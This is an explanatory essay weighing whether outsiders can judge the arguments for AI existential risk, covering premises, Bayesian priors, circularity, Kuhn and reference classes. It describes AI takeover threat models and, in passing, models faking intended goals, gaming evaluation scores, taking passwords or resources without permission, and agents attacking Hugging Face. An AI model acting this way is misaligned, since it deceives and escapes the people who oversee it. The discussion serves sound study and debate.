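# Can people who are not yet convinced evaluate the arguments for AI existential risk?

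## What is the argument that outsiders are asked to judge?

The argument for existential risk from artificial intelligence is that increasingly capable AI systems could end human life or human control over the future. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose the power to make important decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and researchers and essayists have restated it many times since. For most of that time, the machines they described did not exist. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 some of the argument's most prominent proponents were warning of disaster within the next few years, though many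 of their premises remained hotly contested.

A *believer* thinks that AI poses a substantial existential risk. The term does not imply that this view rests on faith. A *sceptic* has considered the claim and thinks that the risk is very small or the case for it is weak. An *outsider* has not accepted the argument and does not work in the community that developed it. Many outsiders are not sceptics, because they have never looked closely at the argument or have looked and are still unsure.

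### The argument in five premises

The argument has no official text. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, boiled down what she had heard in countless conversations to three premises, and then listed the holes she saw in them. AI Impacts, the research project on whose blog she posted, has also published a list of ten arguments for existential risk from AI, most of them with counterarguments attached. The one under the heading "competent non-aligned agents" comes closest to hers. Put together and spelled out a little, the two versions come to this:

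1. People will build *superintelligence*: AI systems far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive task that matters.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals of their own, choosing their own steps towards an outcome.
3. Those goals may differ from the ones their makers and users intended. This is *misalignment*.
4. Such systems could gain power over people, and keep it.
5. The result could be human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

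With "may" and "could" in its last three lines, the argument shows only that a catastrophe is possible, which a sceptic can accept without worrying. Grace's version has "likely", "probably" and "very likely" there, and a believer needs wording close to hers to conclude that the risk is *substantial*. Most of the objections are therefore about how likely these claims are.

Grace takes the first premise as given and asks what would follow. The case for the premise is that AI capability keeps rising and companies have strong commercial reasons to push it further. The main objection is that there may be little of what she calls headroom, the room for improvement above human level. Nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a competent person, and an AI system probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic. Grace guesses that there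 is a lot of headroom in the tasks that matter, but she does not think this is obvious.

Commercial incentives also support the second premise, because a system that can take an objective and work out the steps saves its owner work. Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers very different things. At one extreme is a *utility maximiser*, which always takes whatever action scores best on a fixed ranking of outcomes. It has a reason to seize anything that gives it leverage, potentially every resource there is. At the other extreme is a thermostat. In between, Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a vast number of reflexes of the form "if X, then do Y". It reliably tidies the house, but nothing in it pushes towards finding strange new ways to tidy or making itself more single-minded. The later premises require systems near the maximiser end of the range. Buyers may well prefer systems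 that are less goal-directed than that, because destructive side effects make a product worse.

For the third premise, believers point out that nobody knows how to write human values down as an instruction, and that a system trained on examples may end up with a goal other than the intended one. They add that a small error in its values could be as bad as a large one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's earliest advocates, gave the example that if boredom were left out of human values, the best possible future might be one perfect moment on repeat. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever leave it out. They make small errors throughout the image instead, and similarly small errors in values might be tolerable, since people already differ in what they value. She allows that this reassurance would fail if training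 produced a system that understood its situation and faked the intended goals until it was free to act on others, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

The fourth premise usually comes with the analogy that humans dominate other species because they are cleverer, so something cleverer still would dominate humans. Grace thinks this gets human history wrong. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can have drinks shipped from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered, stored and shared. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann on the staff. An AI somewhat cleverer than any single person would still have to match whole societies, and it might have to do so without wages, legal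 rights or anyone's trust. Grace acknowledges that this objection is weaker than it first looks, because her best guess is that AI systems would beat humans at the things that made Bob powerful, which are absorbing the common stock of knowledge and coordinating with each other.

Believers argue that the outcome would be fatal, not merely unpleasant, because almost any ambitious goal consumes resources that people also need. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. In principle both can have their way, since red cubes are possible, but they become rivals when energy runs short. But she also notes that for nearly every goal a human has ever had, taking over the universe would be a ludicrously inefficient way to achieve it. How much more efficient it would be for an AI is an empirical question that the argument leaves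 open. AI Impacts adds that in the modern world powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent.

Another objection applies to all five premises at once. Grace rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still holds: corporations pursue goals, those goals are not quite ours, and corporations can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity. Believers can reply that corporations consist of people, who restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace accepts that such replies may be right, but says the argument should then mention the differences, because its conclusion depends on them. She considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but does not see how anyone could find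 it overwhelmingly likely.

Rejecting the five premises does not answer every argument on the AI Impacts list, because at least two of the others do not require a machine with goals of its own. In one, AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies and makes them available to more people. In another, AI gives some group of humans the power to impose a future that everyone else would find catastrophic.

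### Credences and how to revise them

An outsider who finds some of this plausible and some of it doubtful needs a way to say how much. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. People in this debate often trade credences in an AI-caused existential catastrophe under the name *P(doom)*, frequently without saying by what date or what would count. A *prior* is the credence someone holds before taking a given argument or piece of evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

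$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. At this time of year it rains about one night in five, so the prior is 0.2 and the prior odds are 1 to 4. The pavement outside is wet, which would happen after 90% of rainy nights and perhaps 15% of dry ones, because the council sometimes washes the street. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.15, which is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives new odds of 6 to 4, so the credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

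A neighbour who saw a confident forecast of a dry night might have started at odds of 1 to 49, or 2%. She looks at the same pavement, agrees about the factor of 6, and ends at 6 to 49, or about 11%. Neither of them has made a mistake. They agree about what the evidence is worth but reach different conclusions because they started from different odds, and much of the disagreement over AI may be of this kind.

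The rule also doesn't allow counting the same evidence twice. If the next street is wet too, that does not justify a second factor of 6, because whatever wetted the first street probably wetted the second. AI Impacts similarly warns that its ten arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. An outsider who found each of the ten mildly persuasive therefore could not simply multiply ten likelihood ratios and arrive at near-certainty.

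### Which premises has 2026 tested?

When Grace wrote in August 2022, nearly all of the argument concerned future technology, but that is no longer true of the first premise. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, over six weeks with the company's AI model Claude. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told *The New York Times* that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result, as reported in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. As of 21 November, independent experts had not yet checked the proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even if the proof fails, it would have been hard to imagine in 2022 that a leading mathematician would be nearly certain of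 such a proof made with AI.

Believers worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, because that is the route they usually propose from today's systems to superintelligence. Grace objected in 2022 that a feedback loop can run at any speed, and that anyone confident of doom should give some evidence that this one was fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offered such evidence on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that AI's growing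 part in the research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Much of the removed evidence was open to several readings anyway. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI published richer data that month and found only a small increase in how fast its own models were improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed 23% in March and 46% in October.

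That is a doubling in seven months, but the agents still failed more than half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam instead estimates how long a task can be before the success rate drops below 80%. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the company's figures in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks had suggested tasks more than thirty times as long.

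AI models appear to be weakest at tasks that require judgement. METR researchers published new tests on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong of the research institute Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's own index, did the institute's real work to the standard it expects of an employee. So the first premise has strong support as a claim about the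 direction of progress, but it is still a forecast as a claim about nearly every cognitive task that matters.

The evidence on the second premise has also changed. Grace had described a future in which her doubts about it proved right, with customers mostly wanting systems that turn an input into an output, and few that try to bring something about in the world. Companies now compete to sell the second kind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. Companies are thus selling systems that carry out long plans without a person at each step. But an engineer chose the goal in this case, and the episode doesn't show whether the model has aims that outlast an assignment.

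Misalignment in the modest sense has also been documented. Mother Jones reports that frontier models tend to put a good score on an evaluation ahead of what their designers wanted, most visibly when AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. As of 2026, it is not known whether more capable systems would have goals that are far from human ones and stable over years. The status of the fourth and fifth premises has not changed since 2022. No AI system has taken lasting power over a society, and the arguments for and against these premises still consist of theory and of analogies with species, corporations and colonies.

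### Three puzzles for the unconvinced

To judge how probable the second premise is, an outsider has to know what "goal" means in it, and the meaning that makes the later premises work comes from the believers' theory of what an advanced mind would be like. Grace also finds "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" vague, though she guesses that someone could make them precise without undermining the argument. Perhaps, then, nobody can assess the argument without first accepting a large part of it, in which case an outsider's verdict is worthless whether they accept or reject the conclusion.

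The second puzzle is how an outsider can decide whether the arguments are worth the time it takes to study them. The literature is enormous, and working through it is worthwhile only if there is a reasonable chance that the danger is real and that knowing about it would change what the reader does. But the reader would be studying the literature to find out how real the danger is. A believer will say that the stakes justify years of study, while someone who puts the probability at one in a million may see no reason to finish the first article. It is hard to see how either could persuade the other without assuming an answer about the danger itself.

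The third is whether any evidence could settle the matter. Mowshowitz, a believer, made only minor changes to his views after METR's report, because he had expected something like it. According to Mother Jones, a sceptic about runaway self-improvement wrote that the report "is missing too much". More openness from Anthropic would help with that dispute, but not much with the last two premises, where the conclusive observation would be the catastrophe itself. Sceptics predict that nothing terrible will happen in a given year, and most believers predict the same for every year before the catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio of a quiet year is close to 1. An outsider needs an observation that the two sides expect with very different probabilities, and that can arrive while there is still something to decide.

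## Must you accept the premises before you can assess the argument?

Whether you must accept the premises first depends on what "accept" means. It can mean supposing a premise is true to see what would follow, or it can mean believing it. It can also mean adopting the concepts used to state the premise and the standards used to judge it, for instance by describing AI systems in terms of their goals and counting thought experiments as evidence.

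An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. To check this, you only have to suppose that the premises are true. For example, if all herrings can climb trees, and anything that can climb a tree can escape a flood, then all herrings can escape a flood. You can see that this argument is valid without believing that herrings can climb trees. Sceptics often treat believers' arguments this way. The blogger internetofbugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, lists the steps from the risk of extinction to a ban on superintelligence, then reasons "as if the above were ironclad" and argues that imposing such a ban everywhere is effectively impossible.

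To judge whether a premise is plausible, an outsider has to learn what believers mean by words such as "goal" and "power". The worry is that an outsider who learns those concepts will accept the conclusion along with them.

### Loaded words

In philosophy, someone *begs the question* if they assume what they are trying to prove. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) remarks that "P, therefore P" is valid but useless for establishing P. In practice, the assumption is usually built into a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering people. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether an execution is murder. One remedy is to replace the loaded word with a neutral one. Defenders of capital punishment will agree that it requires deliberately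 killing people. The argument then needs another premise about when killing is wrong, which the two sides can debate.

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, define intelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, argues that this begs the question. The reviewer says the definition "builds their conclusion into their premise" because it makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent.

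I̶t is only half a flaw, because a definition cannot bring a machine into existence.

If intelligence includes steering, a superintelligence would steer the world by definition, but it becomes harder to show that anyone will build one. A system that only proves theorems would no longer be evidence that superintelligence is coming. The argument fails only if someone cites theorem-provers to show that superintelligence is coming and then switches to the broader definition to show that it will be dangerous. That would be equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, which can make an invalid argument look valid. The same mistake is possible with "goal", which can mean either an assignment or an aim that the system would defend against anyone who tried to change it.

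Someone who doubts that a capable system will seek power can still restate that premise in neutral words. Believers usually support it with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. "Power" can mean money, computing capacity, passwords, copies of itself and control over the off switch. "Seeking" can mean acquiring more of these than the user permitted, and "capable" can mean scoring high on some set of tasks. The premise then becomes a prediction that as scores rise, systems doing many different kinds of task will more often take these things without permission. A sceptic can understand this prediction, bet against it and help design the test without deciding whether a machine really wants anything.

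But this leaves out believers' main worry. They expect a sufficiently advanced system to resemble Grace's utility maximiser even in situations that no test has covered, such as a real opportunity to take control. Taking a password during a test doesn't establish that, because the system might instead run on habits, as her household robot does, and some of those habits might be bad. People who think in terms of final goals will see the stolen password as an early example of what is coming, but it will look like a bug to people who think in terms of habits. Whether "almost any goal" would reward gaining power also depends on how one counts goals. Perhaps most goals chosen at random would, but companies do not choose training objectives at random.

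### Evidence that relies on the conclusion

Alston describes a subtler kind of circularity, which he calls *epistemic circularity*. Suppose someone wants to show that eyesight is reliable. When a friend reports seeing a goldfinch outside the window, they look and find that the friend is right. After many such checks, they conclude that eyesight is nearly always right. They have no reason to trust their premises unless they already trust eyesight, even though "eyesight is reliable" isn't one of those premises.

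He argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if seeing something can justify a belief without prior proof that eyesight works. But it cannot rationally persuade someone who doubts eyesight even in practice, because that person will also doubt every premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later admission that one can say the same of crystal balls, because if gazing into them is reliable, its track record will show that it is.

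A believer may count a model's bad behaviour as a sign of hidden goals and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding them well. They could be right, but even a long list of cases interpreted this way gives people who don't already believe in hidden goals no reason to do so. A sceptic argues in the same way if they attribute every incident to a software bug because they assume software can only have bugs.

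Eyesight is an extreme case, however, because any check on it eventually involves the senses. The encyclopedia also describes a driver called Roxanne, invented by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who tests her fuel gauge by noting that whenever it reads "full", the tank is full. Her test is worthless because she knows about the tank only from the gauge, but she could check the tank with a dipstick. AI researchers can make a similar independent check on some questions. For example, they can give a model different information about whether anyone is watching and compare what it does. They have no such check for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

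### Kuhn's circle

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) thought that logic and experiment could not fully settle differences between scientists with rival frameworks, which he called *paradigms*. Scientists learn a paradigm's theory, methods and standards together, so the supporters of two paradigms disagree even about what counts as a problem or a solution. "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence," he wrote. He didn't think this circularity made the arguments wrong. A person who reasons from inside a paradigm can show others what it would be like to work there, which may be very persuasive, but cannot compel anyone who refuses to accept its premises.

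Kuhn's account of gravity shows how standards affect the assessment of a theory. Many seventeenth-century scientists held that bodies could act on each other only by contact. By that standard, Newton's gravity was an "occult quality", no better than saying that a stone falls because it is in its nature to fall. Some rejected his theory for this reason, and others spent decades looking for a mechanism. Physicists eventually gave up the standard because they could not do without Newton's work and could not make it meet that standard.

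There is a similar clash of standards over AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a distinction the researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew between engineering and philosophical approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from the problems of existing systems, while those who take the philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible today. To an engineer, a thought experiment may not look like evidence. One AI expert complained to Field about a text on AI risk: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Someone who takes the philosophical approach can answer that waiting for evidence from real systems is a bad policy if the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

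Even so, Kuhn's own book suggests that outsiders can understand a paradigm they reject. He explains how phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was present in everything combustible, accounted for why things burn and why metals have more in common than their ores do. Readers can easily follow this explanation without coming to believe in phlogiston. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a related objection, discussed in an essay on Elucidations, that if we can translate a paradigm into our own language, it is hard to see how it could belong to a different world. According to Edward (2024), in *Summary of some criticisms (from others) of Thomas Kuhn on science*, Israel Scheffler pointed out that Kuhn compares adopting a paradigm to a religious conversion, yet offers readers historical evidence so that they can deliberate about his own paradigm.

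Kuhn later wrote that even an "uncommitted observer" could usually tell a later scientific theory from its ancestor by criteria such as accuracy of prediction and the number of problems solved. Newton's theory was so useful for solving problems that it won over people whose standards it did not meet. Neither side has a similar record on whether a superintelligence would take control, so an outsider who understands both frameworks perfectly may still have little basis for choosing between them on that question.

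### An argument or a worldview?

Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist trained in philosophy, concluded after reading Yudkowsky and Soares that believers are selling a worldview rather than making an argument. She usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument, but this time each side convinced her while she was reading it, and she could not hold both views at once. She compared the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. She describes a worldview as a combination of assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, ways of making predictions, and values, which fit together so well that an outsider can easily miss a faulty part. She says the same of the "normalists", who expect society to adapt to AI as it adapted to electricity.

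Other critics of the book have found such hidden parts. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* names several assumptions that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend: that the danger will come from a single superintelligence, that other systems cannot monitor or counter it, and that it can improve its own code so much that its supply of computing power hardly matters. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they have "no standard argument to respond to". They think the book comes closest to one, but say it relies on parables and analogies and never lays out its premises cleanly.

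The best reply to Samuel is that every large empirical theory brings its own concepts, and people can learn them without believing the theory. A creationist can learn what biologists mean by "fitness" and then say which claims about it they reject. Much of the case for AI risk doesn't need special vocabulary. Lawfare's review reduces the book's thesis to three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The reviewers consider all three open, and people can understand them without sharing MIRI's views.

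Asterisk's list also weakens the stronger form of Samuel's charge. If a reviewer can single out the assumption of a single superintelligence and ask what happens without it, the parts of the argument can be examined separately. Samuel herself recommends taking the stories apart. She is probably right that reading one persuasive book at a time is a poor way to compare them. Believers who want outsiders to judge their argument should state its premises more plainly, though it is still an argument when they are stated badly.

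### Do doubters lack the concepts?

If outsiders need the concepts, perhaps many experts doubt the conclusion because they never learned those concepts. Field looked into this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, a total of 111 AI experts. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks.

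Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with his detailed figures.) The experts who knew the concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that surpass humans), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

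Field's data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading about it. Field acknowledges that people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The professional safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their work, came mostly from the fellowship programme that funded his study. There were probably only seven of them, since their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh.

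Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions. Only 87 people got past this stage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about what proper study would do.

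Another of his results is more useful to the outsider. Although most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. That claim is close to the premise about seeking power, and many respondents must have judged it without knowing the term. They evidently understood it, though they may not have judged it well.

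### Explaining away the other side

When people disagree with a theory for long enough, its supporters may start to explain the disagreement instead of answering it. Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled that in Vienna in 1919, admirers of Marx put disbelief down to class interest, and admirers of Freud put it down to repressions that needed treatment. Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who had never seen the child, explained the case at once and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child, as needing to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and also a man who dies trying to save one, as needing to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

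Psychoanalysis is a hard example because its explanation of doubters follows from the theory. If people really do repress painful truths about themselves, some of them will reject psychoanalysis for that reason. Freud also described it in 1923 as a way to investigate mental processes "almost inaccessible in any other way", in a definition that Kayaalp (2021), in *Karl Popper and Psychoanalysis Reconsidered*, quotes. A doubter who doesn't trust the method therefore has few other ways to check its results. Popper himself believed that much of what Freud and Adler said was of considerable importance. So a theory that explains away its critics may well be true, but it gains no support from having critics. People would object to a false theory of repression too, which puts the likelihood ratio of their objections near 1 at best. (Popper's broader demand, that a scientific theory should rule some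 observations out, is a separate matter.)

Critics of AI risk have many explanations for why people believe in it. An essay on the Social Science Research Council's website treats the warnings as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", an explanation similar to the Freudian ones Popper criticized. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attributes Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign to a hidden "anti-human worldview" and calls the content of their book less interesting than what it leaves out. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* describes frightening talk from AI companies as a marketing strategy. The blogger daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, thinks prominent believers keep warning about AI risk because their wealth, fame and status now depend on it.

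People who believe in the risk also attribute disagreement to bias or self-interest. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, called a 2021 paper on objections to AI safety "AI Risk Denialism". Field compares scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science, and suggests that participants whose views hardly moved after the reading may have been defensive. But they may have found five minutes of reading unconvincing. Salary is another convenient explanation. Upton Sinclair remarked that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This is easy to say of Barnett and colleagues, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and whose essay opens with critics who say that this work will destroy the world.

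Researchers can check salary as an explanation, unlike repression. If salary explained much of the doubt, people in industry should be more dismissive than academics. Field's industry respondents did agree slightly more that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale). But they agreed slightly less that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (2.71 against 2.93), and less that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). The survey seems to have had only 14 industry respondents, so it does little to refute the salary explanation, but it doesn't support it either.

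Explaining a belief by the believer's interests or temperament doesn't show whether the belief is true, even when the explanation is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an industrialist's study of pollution at his own factory may be sound even though its result suits him. His interest is a reason to look at the measurements rather than take his word for it. If an engineer's salary would lead her to doubt AI risk whether or not the risk was real, her doubt is no evidence against it. Nor is a person's belief evidence for AI risk if he has an apocalyptic temperament and would have believed in some catastrophe anyway. An outsider can disregard both opinions but still has to decide whether a capable system would seek power.

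## What probability should an unconvinced person start from?

To calculate a new credence with Bayes' rule, a person needs a prior, and nobody has a record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to estimate one. People usually estimate it instead from a *reference class*, a set of past cases to which they compare the new case. For example, an insurer who knows only which city a driver lives in can start from that city's accident rate.

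People take the *outside view* when they judge a case by how similar cases turned out, and the *inside view* when they judge it from its own details. If a builder's schedule for a new kitchen is six weeks but his last dozen kitchens took ten weeks each, the inside view gives six weeks and the outside view gives ten, which is probably the better estimate. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes, or sets of similar cases, for the danger from superhuman AI. It cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who thought the outside view much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both views with equal skill.

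The method works for kitchens because a new kitchen resembles earlier ones about as closely as they resemble each other. Nothing in the past resembles superintelligence that closely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a spectrum of events that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitical events, with extinction from AI well beyond the far end. They say that in practice people always choose a reference class by intuition, and that no class is close enough to AI to base a probability on. People who use reference classes for AI anyway get answers ranging from about 0% to about 100%.

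### Doomsdays, inventions and species

Sceptics sometimes compare AI risk to failed predictions of the apocalypse. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming on 22 October 1844, and many other groups have set dates that passed without incident. Someone who starts from this track record would give AI risk a probability close to zero. Believers answer that their argument is based on how developers train AI systems, while Miller's was based on the Bible. They can add that a record of human extinction predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

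Another problem with using this class as a prior at all is that a history of false prophecy doesn't show how likely doom is. It is only a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that someone is predicting doom. Similarly, if a smoke alarm goes off at random, hearing it should leave you thinking a fire is as likely as you did before.

New technologies that people feared and then managed are a more natural comparison, since AI is plainly a technology. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption for someone who knows almost nothing about a rate, called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *n* threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is

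$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

Seven harmless cases give a probability of about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%. His own estimates range from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending largely on whether he counts individual inventions or broad categories of them. Believers object that no earlier invention had aims of its own. People made steam engines safe by learning from the ones that exploded, they argue, but an AI with its own aims might try to stop people from repairing it.

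Believers prefer to compare AI with more capable species that displaced less capable ones. About half of all species of megafauna (the largest land animals) and about two-thirds of the genera died out after humans arrived. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander gets the figure up to about 100% by counting the roughly dozen times that a more intelligent species of human ancestor appeared and its predecessor vanished. He does this mainly to show how easy it is to find a reference class that suits a conclusion. His count also includes species that evolved into their successors, as though the successors had killed them.

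Sceptics can lower the figure just as easily. Freitas-Groff points out that humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaging over all eight lowers the 50% to about 6%, and averaging over some 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. A sceptic will also say that evolution shaped animals to compete for food and territory, whereas companies choose what to train an AI system for and can retrain it.

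Choosing between the last two classes is close to deciding whether to accept the argument's second premise. Classing AI as a species rather than an invention means treating it as something with interests of its own rather than as a tool. An outsider who starts from a high prior because AI is like a new species has therefore already used the claim that it will have goals, and cannot count that claim again as a reason to raise their credence.

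Someone who is unsure which reference class fits AI can weight each class by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if AI is like earlier inventions and 30% if it is like a more capable species, and an outsider is 90% confident that the invention comparison is right. The prior is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the comparison they consider unlikely. To get a prior of 0.1% while keeping the 30% figure, they would have to be more than 99% sure that AI is not like a more capable species. A sceptic can avoid needing that much certainty by arguing that 30% is far too high, as Carlsmith's chimpanzee example suggests.

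Freitas-Groff's reference classes give probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. Their ordinary weighted average is about 4%, but a geometric average, which gives more influence to very small numbers, is about 0.03%. He gets much higher figures, from 5% to 60%, for AI control over the resources humans now have. He expects existential risk to lie between the two ranges because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. He calls the exercise rough, and many of his inputs are judgement calls, so it is mainly useful for showing what follows from a given starting point.

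An unconvinced person could reasonably start almost anywhere in his range for extinction, and somewhat higher for existential risk as a whole. Someone who starts at one in a million, or at 90%, needs a specific argument about AI, because the comparisons alone don't support either number. Yudkowsky complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that people invoke the outside view to cut off unsettled debates. That is a fair complaint about someone who names a reference class and stops listening, but not about someone who takes a starting number from the class and then adjusts it for the details of the case.

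### How many false alarms have there been?

A past warning about a technology counts as a relevant false alarm only if it was about extinction and someone who understood the technology took it seriously. People often use a looser standard when they say that every major technology has frightened someone and that AI is just the latest.

Very few warnings pass this test. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which were killing people. Opponents of nuclear power have mostly feared meltdowns and radiation. None of these was a claim that humanity would die out. Before 2000, people feared widespread disruption, with computers misreading the date and banks, hospitals and power grids failing. Little happened, partly because programmers had spent years fixing the software, so it's hard to say whether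 this was a false alarm or a real danger that people dealt with in time.

Two false alarms concerned the end of the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. In 2008 a lawsuit in Hawaii sought to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already examined and rejected that idea. In both cases the people who understood the technology could show why the fear was mistaken. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and some prominent AI scientists are worried. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens have also prompted serious warnings of extinction, but those dangers remain, so they cannot count as false alarms yet.

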